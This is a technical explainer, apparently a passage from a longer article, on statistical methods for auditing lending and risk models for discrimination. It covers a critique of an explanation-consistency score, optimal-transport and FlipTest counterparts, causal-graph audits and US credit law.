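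$$C=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}-\frac{\tilde u}{\lVert\tilde u\rVert}\right\rVert_2=\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The result is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The full name, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency, is confusing because a *higher* score means *less* consistent explanations. The score for a whole model is the average over everyone.

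The woman and Ben get a consistency score of 0.298. Without the 5-point penalty for sex, it would be 0.293, so a plainly illegal feature of the model barely changes the score. If the penalty for living in the north were removed too, the score would still be 0.16, only because their finances differ. The raw attributions showed the 5 points exactly, but scaling and combining the attributions hides them. Scaling also hides differences in strength. If a model gave women half as much credit as men for every good feature and half as much blame for every bad one, the arrows would point the same way and the score would be 0.

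Popoola and Sheppard then sort pairs into four classes, or "regimes":

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | A: fully fair | B: hidden bias |
| Different predictions | C: outcome unfair | D: severely unfair |

They are most interested in Regime B because audits that look only at decisions can't detect it. But they don't state how high the consistency score must be to count as different reasoning, and the share of applicants in Regime B depends on that cutoff. They place models with an average score of about 0.29 on the synthetic data "near the boundary" between A and B, which suggests the cutoff is close to that. If the cutoff is 0.3 and the model refuses both the woman and Ben, their pair narrowly counts as fully fair.

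Matching on the label can also put a redlining model in the "fully fair" class. In the two-sided city, the lender refuses everyone from the north, and a model trained on its decisions does the same. If the label is the lender's decision, then a refused Black applicant lives in the north, and so do the matched white applicant and the baseline. The address therefore contributes nothing to either explanation, and no other feature affects the model's predictions. The consistency score is 0 and the predictions agree, so the pair falls in Regime A.

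### Training a model to give consistent explanations

Because the consistency score changes smoothly with the network's weights, a developer can reduce it during training. Popoola and Sheppard minimise

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_{\text{EO}}L_{\text{EO}}+\lambda_{\text{CEC}}\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}C_i^2$$

The first term measures prediction error. The second penalises unequal error rates between groups, as in the equalized odds test. The third is the average squared consistency score over a batch of m applicants. They set both λs, the penalty weights, to 1 and estimate that training takes three to five times as long as usual.

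They tested this on German Credit, Adult Income, HMDA and the synthetic data. The protected attribute was sex in the first two and race, as white or non-white, in HMDA. Each test used five folds, meaning that they split the records into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They compared the penalised model with six alternatives:

- an unconstrained neural network
- Disparate Impact Remover, which alters the training data
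- Hardt post-processing, which adjusts the decision cutoffs after training
- Agarwal reductions, which build fairness constraints into training
- a Lagrangian method, which also trains under constraints
- adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second one that tries to detect the group

The main results compare the unconstrained network with the penalised one:

| Dataset | Consistency score, unconstrained | Penalised | Share in Regime B, unconstrained | Penalised |
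|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| Adult Income | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| HMDA | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% |
| Synthetic | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% |

The penalised model had the lowest consistency score on all four datasets. Its AUC was lower than the unconstrained network's on German Credit (0.693 against 0.735) and Adult Income (0.876 against 0.907), and about the same on the other two.

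The HMDA results contain several problems. Popoola and Sheppard's text gives the penalised score as 0.26, a reduction of 28%, while their table gives 0.159, a reduction of 56%. They explain the "smaller relative improvement" on HMDA by arguing that regulation has already removed the most overt bias from mortgage lending, but the table's 56% is not far from the 63% reduction on German Credit. The table also gives the penalised model's AUC as 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.078, which is impossible. An AUC can't exceed 1, so five values that average 0.995 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.012.

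The accuracy is also suspicious. The unconstrained network reached an AUC of 0.998 on HMDA, whereas Ghoba and Colaner's networks reached about 0.77 when predicting approvals. Popoola and Sheppard's inputs may have included fields that lenders fill in only after deciding, such as the interest rate. If so, the explanations show how a network recognises a decision from information recorded afterwards, which has little to do with how anyone assesses an applicant.

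Three of the fairness methods put about 90% of German Credit applicants in Regime B, more than the unconstrained network did. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that fixing outcomes can make hidden bias worse. At least one of these results looks like an implementation error. Hardt post-processing changes only the cutoffs, so it should leave the network's scores and their integrated gradients unchanged. But on the synthetic data, its consistency score was 0.601, compared with 0.293 for the unconstrained network. It also had the largest equalized odds gap of any method there, 0.596, although it is designed to close that gap.

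### Judging the model by its own training target

The penalised model's low consistency scores show that the training worked as intended, but they aren't independent evidence of fairness, since the test uses the same measure as the training. The same problem affects another comparison, in which Popoola and Sheppard count how often no rival beats a model on all three of accuracy, equalized odds and consistency. The penalised model passes in all 20 cases (five folds on four datasets), and the unconstrained network comes second with 13. But any model with the lowest consistency score in a fold passes, however it does on the other two measures. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that their model has a "structural advantage" here.

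They also argue that consistent reasoning leads to fair outcomes. On German Credit, a network trained with the consistency penalty but without the equalized odds penalty had an equalized odds gap of exactly zero, and they suggest that procedural fairness may be "the more fundamental objective". There is a duller explanation. That network's F1 score was 0.8235, and 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks. A model that approves everyone is right about 70% of its approvals and finds all the good risks, so its F1 score is

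$$\frac{2\times0.7\times1}{0.7+1}=0.8235$$

Approving everyone also gives both groups identical error rates, so the network had probably stopped refusing anyone. Popoola and Sheppard report "near-constant predictions" under stronger penalties. Even with both penalties, their model's average F1 score on German Credit was 0.815, slightly lower than approving everyone would score.

In the same experiment, adding only the equalized odds penalty raised the Regime B share from 70.5% to 71.4%. Popoola and Sheppard interpret this as confirming that outcome constraints can make hidden bias worse. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 210 people, which would make the increase two people. The equalized odds gap, which the penalty was meant to reduce, also rose from 0.26 to 0.35.

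### From different explanations to discrimination

To connect the consistency score with discrimination, Popoola and Sheppard offer a theorem entitled "Baseline Consistency Isolates Discrimination". It assumes that the model's slopes are roughly constant on the way from the baseline to each person. Then, for any feature k other than the protected attribute,

$$\text{IG}_k(x;b)-\text{IG}_k(\tilde x;b)\approx(x_k-\tilde x_k)\,g_k$$

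where g_k is the slope at the applicant's record. The baseline has cancelled out, and the difference in attributions depends only on the difference in the feature and on the slope.

The proof uses the applicant's slope for both people. That assumes what the audit is supposed to test, because a model that weighs income differently for the counterpart has a different slope at his record. With g̃_k for his slope, the subtraction gives

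$$(x_k-\tilde x_k)\,g_k+(\tilde x_k-b_k)(g_k-\tilde g_k)$$

The second term is the difference in reasoning, and it drops out under the theorem's assumption that the slopes are equal. This term also contains the baseline, so the baseline no longer cancels when the reasoning differs. If the counterpart earns exactly the baseline income, the term is zero, and the audit can't detect a difference in how the model weighs his income.

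A second result is that the consistency score is above zero for almost any model whose slopes differ between the two people. Slopes can differ even in a model that ignores group, though Popoola and Sheppard describe models with differing slopes as weighing a feature "differently across groups". Suppose a model that ignores group adds 2 points for each $1,000 of income up to $65,000 and half a point for each $1,000 after that. Its slope is 2 for the woman on $60,000 and 0.5 for Ben on $70,000. If they swapped incomes, their slopes would swap too. Many sensible credit models curve like this, because an extra $10,000 matters more to someone on a low income.

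Attributions are also unreliable for estimating a model's slopes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. They proved that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves near a particular record. For example, suppose a model's score rises by 10 points as income goes from $50,000 to $55,000, then falls by 10 points by $60,000. With a baseline of $50,000, income gets an attribution of zero for someone earning $60,000, although the score is changing steeply there. The paper also shows that two models can behave identically near a person's record but have different attributions for that person. Linear models are an exception. For other models, Bilodeau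 and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and querying the model repeatedly. In a lending audit, that could mean scoring the woman's record with Ben's address.

### The score of a model that ignores group

Popoola and Sheppard accept that a perfectly fair model can score above zero, but they consider the excess "bounded by match quality". However, even a close match doesn't guarantee a low score, because the method scales the arrows to length 1 before comparing them.

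For example, a group-blind model might add 2 points per $1,000 of income and subtract 1 point per percentage point of debt-to-income ratio. The baseline is an income of $50,000 and a ratio of 36%. In each of the following pairs, the man earns $2,000 more than the woman, and his ratio is 38% while hers is 36%, so he scores 2 points more.

| Woman's income | Man's income | Her attributions (income, debt) | His attributions | Consistency score |
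|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $82,000 | +60, 0 | +64, −2 | 0.02 |
| $60,000 | $62,000 | +20, 0 | +24, −2 | 0.04 |
| $49,000 | $51,000 | −2, 0 | +2, −2 | 0.92 |

The match distance is the same in every pair, but the last pair gets almost the worst possible score. Its members are close to the baseline, so their attributions are small and a minor difference in finances turns the arrow around. For any two sets of attributions, the score can't exceed

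$$\frac{\lVert u-\tilde u\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert+\lVert\tilde u\rVert}$$

A good match on F keeps the numerator small only if the model uses little information outside F. The denominator is also small for applicants near the baseline, so the most ordinary applicants are the most likely to appear to have been judged inconsistently.

The synthetic data make it possible to estimate the average score of a group-blind model, because the label depends only on ten independent financial features and random noise. The estimate needs several assumptions:

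- The model is linear, gives the ten features equal weight and uses nothing else.
- The standardised features follow a bell curve, and the baseline is at their average.
- The applicant is at a typical distance from the baseline, √10 or about 3.2, and so is the counterpart.
- The match distance is 1.8, as calculated earlier for ten features and 2,000 candidates.

Scaling the attributions to length 1 then leaves the arrows about 1.8/3.2 apart, so

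$$C\approx\frac12\times\frac{1.8}{3.2}\approx0.28$$

The unconstrained network's measured score was 0.293. The estimate comes from no published source and is only suggestive, because a real network isn't exactly linear and its weights are unequal. The counterpart is probably nearer the baseline than the applicant is, which would raise the estimate to about 0.30, while matching within the same label would lower it slightly. Still, imperfect matching alone could account for nearly all of the measured score.

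The design of the data supports this explanation. Popoola and Sheppard refer to moderate bias "embedded by design", but only the five proxy features differ between the groups. A network that predicts the label well should make little use of them, and theirs reached an AUC of 0.992. Yet they place 38.9% of applicants in the hidden-bias class. The penalty lowered the consistency score only to 0.275, as one would expect if most of the score comes from differences in ten features that the model needs to predict the label.

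On the other datasets, features outside F could have a larger effect. The matching for German Credit leaves out savings and credit history, so the members of a pair can differ widely in both. Suppose the matching on F is perfect, and the features outside F are unrelated within pairs and supply a share s of the squared length of the attributions. A group-blind linear model would then score about √(s/2). If s were five eighths, it would score 0.559, the same as the unconstrained network. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the high scores on German Credit to gender-differentiated lending in 1990s Germany. An auditor would need within-group control matches to tell these two explanations apart, and Popoola and Sheppard report none.

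This also suggests that the penalty discourages a network from using any feature on which matched people differ. That could be useful if the feature is a postcode, but in German Credit it may lead the network to rely less on savings and credit history, which are reasonable grounds for a lending decision.

### Comparing explanations group by group

Wang, Huang and colleagues developed an earlier measure that is less sensitive to random mismatches. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), they pair the most similar people from two groups, but compare the two groups' sets of explanations instead of the explanations within each pair. They measure the distance between the sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. A permutation test then shuffles explanations between the groups to find out how often chance alone would produce such a distance. According to *Procedural Fairness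 and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), a result close to 1 means that the explanations are similar and the process is fair.

If some women are matched with slightly richer counterparts and others with slightly poorer ones, these differences largely balance out across the two sets, as they do in a signed difference in predictions. A group-blind model of the synthetic data should therefore do well on this test, even though its consistency score is about 0.28. But the test can still pick up a systematic difference in finances, or the effect of a legitimate feature that the matching ignored. Wang and colleagues also repeated their analysis with three attribution methods, including integrated gradients, while Popoola and Sheppard used one.

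Popoola and Sheppard are more cautious in their survey than in the matching paper. In the survey, they write that the matching step in Wang and colleagues' measure "may itself be confounded", and that comparing different individuals may confuse legitimate group differences with discrimination. Both objections apply to their own consistency score. They add that unfairness in explanations can't be identified from observational data without causal assumptions. In the matching paper, they disclaim causal validity for the pairs but still call the difference in explanations discriminatory.

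They may be too pessimistic about explanations for altered records. An auditor who has the model can compute these, just as with predictions. A causal model is needed only to determine what record the woman would have had as a man.

### Different reasoning and US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is narrower than Popoola and Sheppard suggest when they write that hidden procedural bias "constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA" and that the Act's prohibition "maps precisely onto" Regime B. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B gives examples of a lender who requires more documents from a minority applicant than from a similar nonminority applicant, or who relaxes credit standards only for the nonminority applicant. Treating applicants differently on a prohibited basis is unlawful if the lender has no legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason or if the stated reason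 is a pretext.

A high consistency score doesn't establish that a difference in treatment has a prohibited basis. The curved model above applies one formula to everyone, and the different slopes for the woman and Ben come from their incomes. A difference in finances is also the kind of legitimate reason the commentary allows.

The lender in Popoola and Sheppard's example, who judges men on credit scores and women on employment history, would be breaking the law. To do the same, a model would need to take sex as an input or infer it from other features. An auditor can see whether sex is an input without comparing explanations, and if the model infers sex, the current commentary requires evidence of intent. The older effects test wouldn't have helped much either, because it concerned unequal outcomes, and both members of a Regime B pair get the same prediction.

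Credit law does require a lender to state its main reasons when it refuses someone. If one applicant's main problem is a low income and her counterpart's is heavy debt, they should receive different notices. A penalty for differences between their explanations could make those notices less useful, unless the model has really stopped relying on the features on which the two applicants differ.

The regulation may change again. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another lawsuit against the CFPB's amendments (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If a court restored the effects test, matched pairs would become more useful for challenging unequal approval rates, such as the 60-point gap in the two-sided city, but plaintiffs who could show only a difference in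 explanations would still have no unequal outcome to challenge.

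## Constructing a counterpart by optimal transport or from several causal graphs

Matching ignores any effect of group membership on an applicant's finances, and structural counterfactuals need a causal model that auditors rarely have. Some researchers replace the causal model with optimal transport, a rule for pairing one whole group with another. Others repeat the audit with many causal models.

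### Pairing people by rank

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. In an audit, the distributions are the women's records and the men's, and the movement needed to pair a woman with a man is usually measured as the squared distance between their records.

Suppose three women earn 45, 50 and 55 (in thousands of dollars) and three men earn 55, 60 and 65. If the auditor can reuse men, nearest-neighbour matching pairs all three women with the man earning 55. Optimal transport must use each man exactly once. Pairing women and men in order of income gives a sum of squared income differences of 10² + 10² + 10² = 300. Pairing the man and woman who both earn 55 reduces their difference to zero but raises the total for the other two pairs to at least 450.

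With one feature and squared distances, the cheapest pairing always keeps people in order. A woman who earns x gets the counterpart

$$T(x)=Q_{\text{men}}\big(R_{\text{women}}(x)\big)$$

where R is her rank, meaning the share of women who earn x or less, and Q is the income of the man at that rank.

In the earlier income equation, men's incomes have the same spread as women's but are 10 higher. Transport therefore pairs the woman who earns 45 with a man of the same income rank within his group, who earns 55, as does her structural counterfactual. Matching pairs her with a man who earns 45. Because the lender's cutoff is 50, an auditor using transport can detect the unfair refusal that matching misses, without needing the equation.

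Transport also works with several features, although "rank" then describes it only loosely. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, mapped the heights and weights of 247 men onto those of 260 women. Their map pairs a man of 190 cm and 80 kg with a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, and both are tall for their sex. If the groups differ in size, transport has to divide people among several counterparts. In the New York mortgage sample, each Black applicant's counterpart would be a weighted mix of about twelve or more white applicants.

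### When ranks would change

Optimal transport assumes that a woman would have kept her relative position if she had been a man. Suppose instead that half the men and half the women have children, and that parenthood raises men's incomes and lowers women's. Fathers earn 70, mothers earn 50, and everyone else earns 60.

| | Income | Structural counterfactual | Transport counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
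| Mother | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Woman without children | 60 | 60 | 70 |

A lender with a cutoff of 65 refuses all the women. It would have approved the mothers, who make up half the group, if they had been men. An audit using optimal transport correctly reports that half the women lost a loan because of their sex, but it identifies them as the women without children.

The income data would not reveal the mistake. An auditor who knows which applicants have children can fix it by running the transport separately for parents and non-parents. But someone has to suspect that parenthood matters, which is the kind of causal knowledge that transport was supposed to replace.

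### FlipTest

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) introduced optimal transport as a way to test classifiers for discrimination in *FlipTest*. They found that exact transport, which pairs real people, was unstable. When they held one record fixed and redrew everyone else 100 times, with 500 people in each group, that record's counterpart changed drastically from one draw to the next. With more features, the counterparts also moved closer to the average.

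They therefore trained a neural network, the generator, to turn a woman's record x into a man's record T(x). A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell these records from those of real men. The generator minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\big(T(x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c\big(x_i,T(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is small when the generated men are hard to distinguish from real men, and the second is small when each generated man is close to the woman he was generated from. The cost function c measures that closeness, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

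The counterparts are therefore not real people. Bank examiners can open a matched man's loan file and ask the lender about it, but a generated man has no file. The generator also reproduces the real distributions only approximately. In the four maps that Black and colleagues checked, the largest gap between a feature's generated and real cumulative distributions ranged from 0.7 to 11 percentage points.

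The auditor runs each person and the generated counterpart through the classifier and counts the "flips", the cases where the two get different decisions:

| Test | Decision worse than the counterpart's | Decision better |
|---|---|---|
| Police risk list, Black people mapped to white | 1,290 | 4 |
| Hiring, women mapped to men | 715 | 1,215 |
| Law school, Black students mapped to white | 835 | 0 |

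The first test used arrest records from Chicago and a classifier that Black and colleagues had deliberately biased by making it rely on drug arrests. The classifier marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 35% of them became low risk after the mapping. The method also ranks features by how much they change in the flipped cases, and it correctly ranked drug arrests first.

The hiring test shows that similar group hiring rates can hide how a model selects people. An invented employer, using a model trained to equalise hiring rates for men and women, hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women. The model achieved these similar rates partly by rewarding long hair. The 715 rejected women whose counterparts got the job tended to have short hair and had much less work experience than those counterparts.

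The same test gives a rough measure of the generator's error. If the pairing uses every real man once, the difference between the two counts of flips must equal the difference in the number of people hired. That difference is about 300 here, but the counts of flips differ by 500. As a separate check on noise, Black and colleagues mapped a distribution onto itself, much like a within-group control match, and found 167 flips one way and 148 the other. They used an unusually complicated classifier for this check so that any errors would show.

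In the law-school test, transport produced 835 flips and the causal model of Kusner and colleagues produced 811, which the paper calls nearly identical. There were no flips in the other direction, so each count equals the difference between the number of Black students who pass and the number of their counterparts who pass. Any method that gives the counterparts roughly the same distribution of grades and test scores as the white students will find about the same difference, however it pairs individuals. The agreement is therefore better evidence that both methods fit the white students' distribution than that they choose the right counterpart for any one student.

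### Which differences transport counts

Because of this arithmetic, a lender that approves two groups at different rates can't pass a transport audit, even if its only criterion is income. Black and colleagues illustrate the contrast with matching using an invented model that predicts risk from the number of prior arrests. In one group 56% of people have two or more arrests, and in the other 25% do. The model treats people with the same number of arrests alike, so comparing similar people finds nothing wrong. Transport pairs someone with one arrest in the less-arrested group with someone who has two to four in the other, and finds 2,572 flips among 10,000 people, all in the same direction. (The paper's own description of these pairs has the groups the wrong way round.)

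They conclude that the choice of test depends on the feature. Comparing people with similar arrest records makes sense if arrests strongly indicate risk, and less sense if arrests have little to do with it.

Lenders would make the same argument about income. In the New York mortgage data, transport would pair a Black applicant on the average income with a white applicant who earns roughly $60,000 more. If the lender approved only the white applicant, it would cite the difference in income, and an examiner would not call the two similarly situated. The pair can instead help measure how much the racial gap in finances disadvantages Black applicants under this lender's rules.

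### When transport reproduces structural counterfactuals

De Lara and colleagues proved that the transport counterpart is exactly the structural counterfactual if the causal graph has no loops and four further conditions hold:

1. Nothing on the record causes the protected attribute, and no hidden factor links the attribute with the record.
2. A person's attribute and record together determine their background factors exactly.
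3. The features are continuous and have finite variances.
4. The map from each person to their structural counterfactual is the gradient of a convex function, which is the equivalent of an increasing function when there are several features.

In the proof, the first condition implies that the men's observed records have the same distribution that the women's would have had if they had been men. The second gives each woman only one structural counterfactual, so the causal model defines a map from the women's distribution onto the men's. By an older theorem, only one such map is the gradient of a convex function, and this map also minimizes the average squared distance between each record and its match. If the causal map is the gradient of a convex function, it must therefore be the optimal transport map.

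Linear equations with additive background factors satisfy the second and fourth conditions, because changing the attribute shifts everyone by the same amount. The income equation, with its shift of 10, is an example. With one feature, the fourth condition means that nobody's rank changes, so the parenthood example violates it.

With several features, transport can fail to recover the structural counterfactual even if ranks stay the same. Suppose that sex has no effect on income, but men save 10 cents more than women out of each dollar they earn. A woman's structural counterfactual then has the same income as she does, and savings higher by a tenth of that income. Her savings rank among people with the same income doesn't change. But the map from women to their counterfactuals is not a gradient, because income affects the shift in savings while savings don't affect the shift in income, and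 in a gradient these two effects must be equal. Transport therefore pairs her with someone else. De Lara and colleagues give a similar example in which the shift depends on the square of another feature.

They consider the first condition "almost systematically verified in fairness problems", since no recorded variable causes someone's race or sex. This overlooks how people enter the data. In the earlier example where women with favourable backgrounds apply less often, the structural counterfactual of the woman earning 45 earns 49, but transport still matches her to a man earning 55.

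A lender can also choose a way of pairing people that makes its classifier look fair. De Lara and colleagues prove that if a classifier approves two groups at the same rate, some pairing exists under which it passes the audit. Suppose a lender approves the 50 richest of 100 men and the 50 poorest of 100 women. If the lender pairs approved women with approved men and refused women with refused men, both people in every pair get the same decision. An auditor who pairs them by income rank would find different decisions in all 100 pairs. De Lara and colleagues warn that this could be used for "fair-washing" and want practitioners to justify their pairing rule.

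### Transport along a causal graph

An auditor who assumes a causal graph but not its equations can transport the features one at a time, in the order the graph gives. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, sort the features so that causes come before effects. They move the first feature to the same rank in the other group, then move each later feature to the same rank among people who share the values of its causes. This gives the right answer in the savings example when the graph has an arrow from income to savings.

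The counterpart's score can depend on the direction of an arrow in the causal graph. In a simulation with two features, one person had a score of 18.2%. The counterpart's score was 61.4% if the first feature caused the second, 56.3% if the second caused the first, and 56.5% under ordinary optimal transport. With the first graph, changing only the person's group lowered the score by 10.7 points, but the changes in the two features then raised it by 15.6 and 38.2 points, so a test that changed only the group would have shown a disadvantage instead of a large advantage.

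On law-school data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared their method with ordinary transport and with a method that preserves ranks by regression. For a model that uses race, the average gap in scores between Black students and their counterparts was 0.372, 0.373 and 0.381, respectively. These averages could hardly have differed much, because all three methods give the counterparts roughly the distribution of the white students, so the average gap is roughly the difference between the two groups' average scores.

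Even when people agree on the causal graph, it does not determine who an applicant's counterpart is. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore treats choosing the counterfactuals as a separate step from fitting the graph, and keeping ranks is one possible choice.

### Auditing over many graphs

Valério and colleagues keep structural counterfactuals and measure how much the result depends on the graph:

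1. The auditor states a few restrictions, such as that nothing on the record causes race.
2. A program resamples the data, usually 100 times, and searches each sample for graphs that fit it. When the data leave an arrow's direction open, it keeps every version.
3. For each graph, it fits linear equations and computes everyone's structural counterfactual.
4. It runs these through the classifier and counts how many predictions change.
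5. The auditor reports the average and the range across graphs.

They first tried this on 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute and two features. For a logistic regression that didn't use the attribute, they calculated how many people with a negative prediction would have received a positive one with the other attribute:

| Restriction on the graphs | Average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
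| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| The features can't cause the attribute | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| The attribute can't directly cause the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

The average of 20.5% is misleading. The unrestricted search returned 327 graphs, three times the 109 that remained when the features were not allowed to cause the attribute. Most likely, about a third of the graphs gave a figure near 60% and the rest gave zero, so hardly any support 20%. An auditor should look at the whole distribution. The last row is more worrying, because an auditor who wrongly ruled out that arrow would clear the model with great confidence.

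They also used COMPAS, a set of Florida court records, to test classifiers that predict reoffending without using race. The restrictions put race, age and sex before all other variables and allowed no arrows among the three. For logistic regression, 39.1% of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend would have had the opposite prediction if they had been white, with a range from 37.4% to 41.7%. For another classifier, the figure was 28.2%, as were both ends of the range.

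The range understates the uncertainty about the effect of race on a prediction. It reflects doubt about the graph and some sampling error, but every graph in the search assumes no hidden causes, and every set of equations is linear. The earlier examples of inherited wealth and parenthood would each violate one of these assumptions without widening the range.

### Graphs over clusters of variables

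Searching for a graph gets harder as the number of variables grows. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) groups the variables into clusters and looks only for arrows between clusters, so the arrows inside a cluster can stay unknown. A lender's data might have one cluster for employment, one for debts and one for the property.

This method is for training a fair model rather than auditing an existing one, and it produces no counterpart for an individual. It is meant to keep the distribution of predictions the same if everyone's protected attribute were set to one value or another. A developer can declare some features admissible, and the comparison then holds them fixed, much as matching holds F fixed.

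To estimate the effect of the attribute, the program has to adjust for the right clusters, but the graph may not determine which clusters those are. Chikahara lists candidate sets of clusters, at least one of which is right for the true graph, estimates the unfairness under each, and penalises the largest estimate during training. An auditor could use the same list and report the estimate for each set.

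| | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, penalised | Unfairness, ordinary model | Unfairness, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.173 | 0.065 |
| Adult Income | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.030 | 0.014 |

On German Credit, the penalty removed more than half of the measured unfairness and barely reduced accuracy. Leaving out the protected attributes gave a lower AUC (0.695) and more unfairness (0.101) than the penalty did. Nobody knows the true graph for these datasets, so Chikahara measured unfairness with graphs from earlier papers. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the features, which is implausible for credit data.

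### The methods side by side

| Method | Is the counterpart a real person? | Does it count effects through finances? | What the auditor has to assume | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Yes | No | F is the right list, and the groups don't differ in relevant ways outside it | Match distance, balance and coverage |
| Exact transport | Yes, or a mix of several | Yes | People would keep their relative position, and the two groups' applicants have similar backgrounds | Whether counterparts change with the sample |
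| Transport by a neural network | No | Yes | The same as for exact transport | How well the generated records fit the other group, and how many flips arise between identical groups |
| Transport along a graph | No | Yes | The graph, and that people keep their rank among those with the same causes | Whether the data contradict the graph, and how other graphs change the result |
| Structural counterfactuals from many graphs | No | Yes | No hidden causes, and the right type of equation | How far the results differ between graphs |
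| Cluster graphs | There is no counterpart | Yes, unless the auditor declares the finances admissible | No hidden causes, and clusters that don't create loops | How far the estimates differ between adjustment sets |

An auditor can run matching and transport on the same model and compare the gaps. For the earlier lender, whose score is income minus 3 points for women, transport gives the same 13-point gap as the structural counterfactual. Matching gives a gap of only 3 points, because the other 10 pass through income.

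Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) formalize this kind of split in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, assigning a share to each feature along the graph. They interpret the shares as causal effects of an attribute such as race only under further assumptions, including that no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome. Without those assumptions, the 10 points describe how the lender's score responds to the income gap between its male and female applicants, whatever caused that gap.
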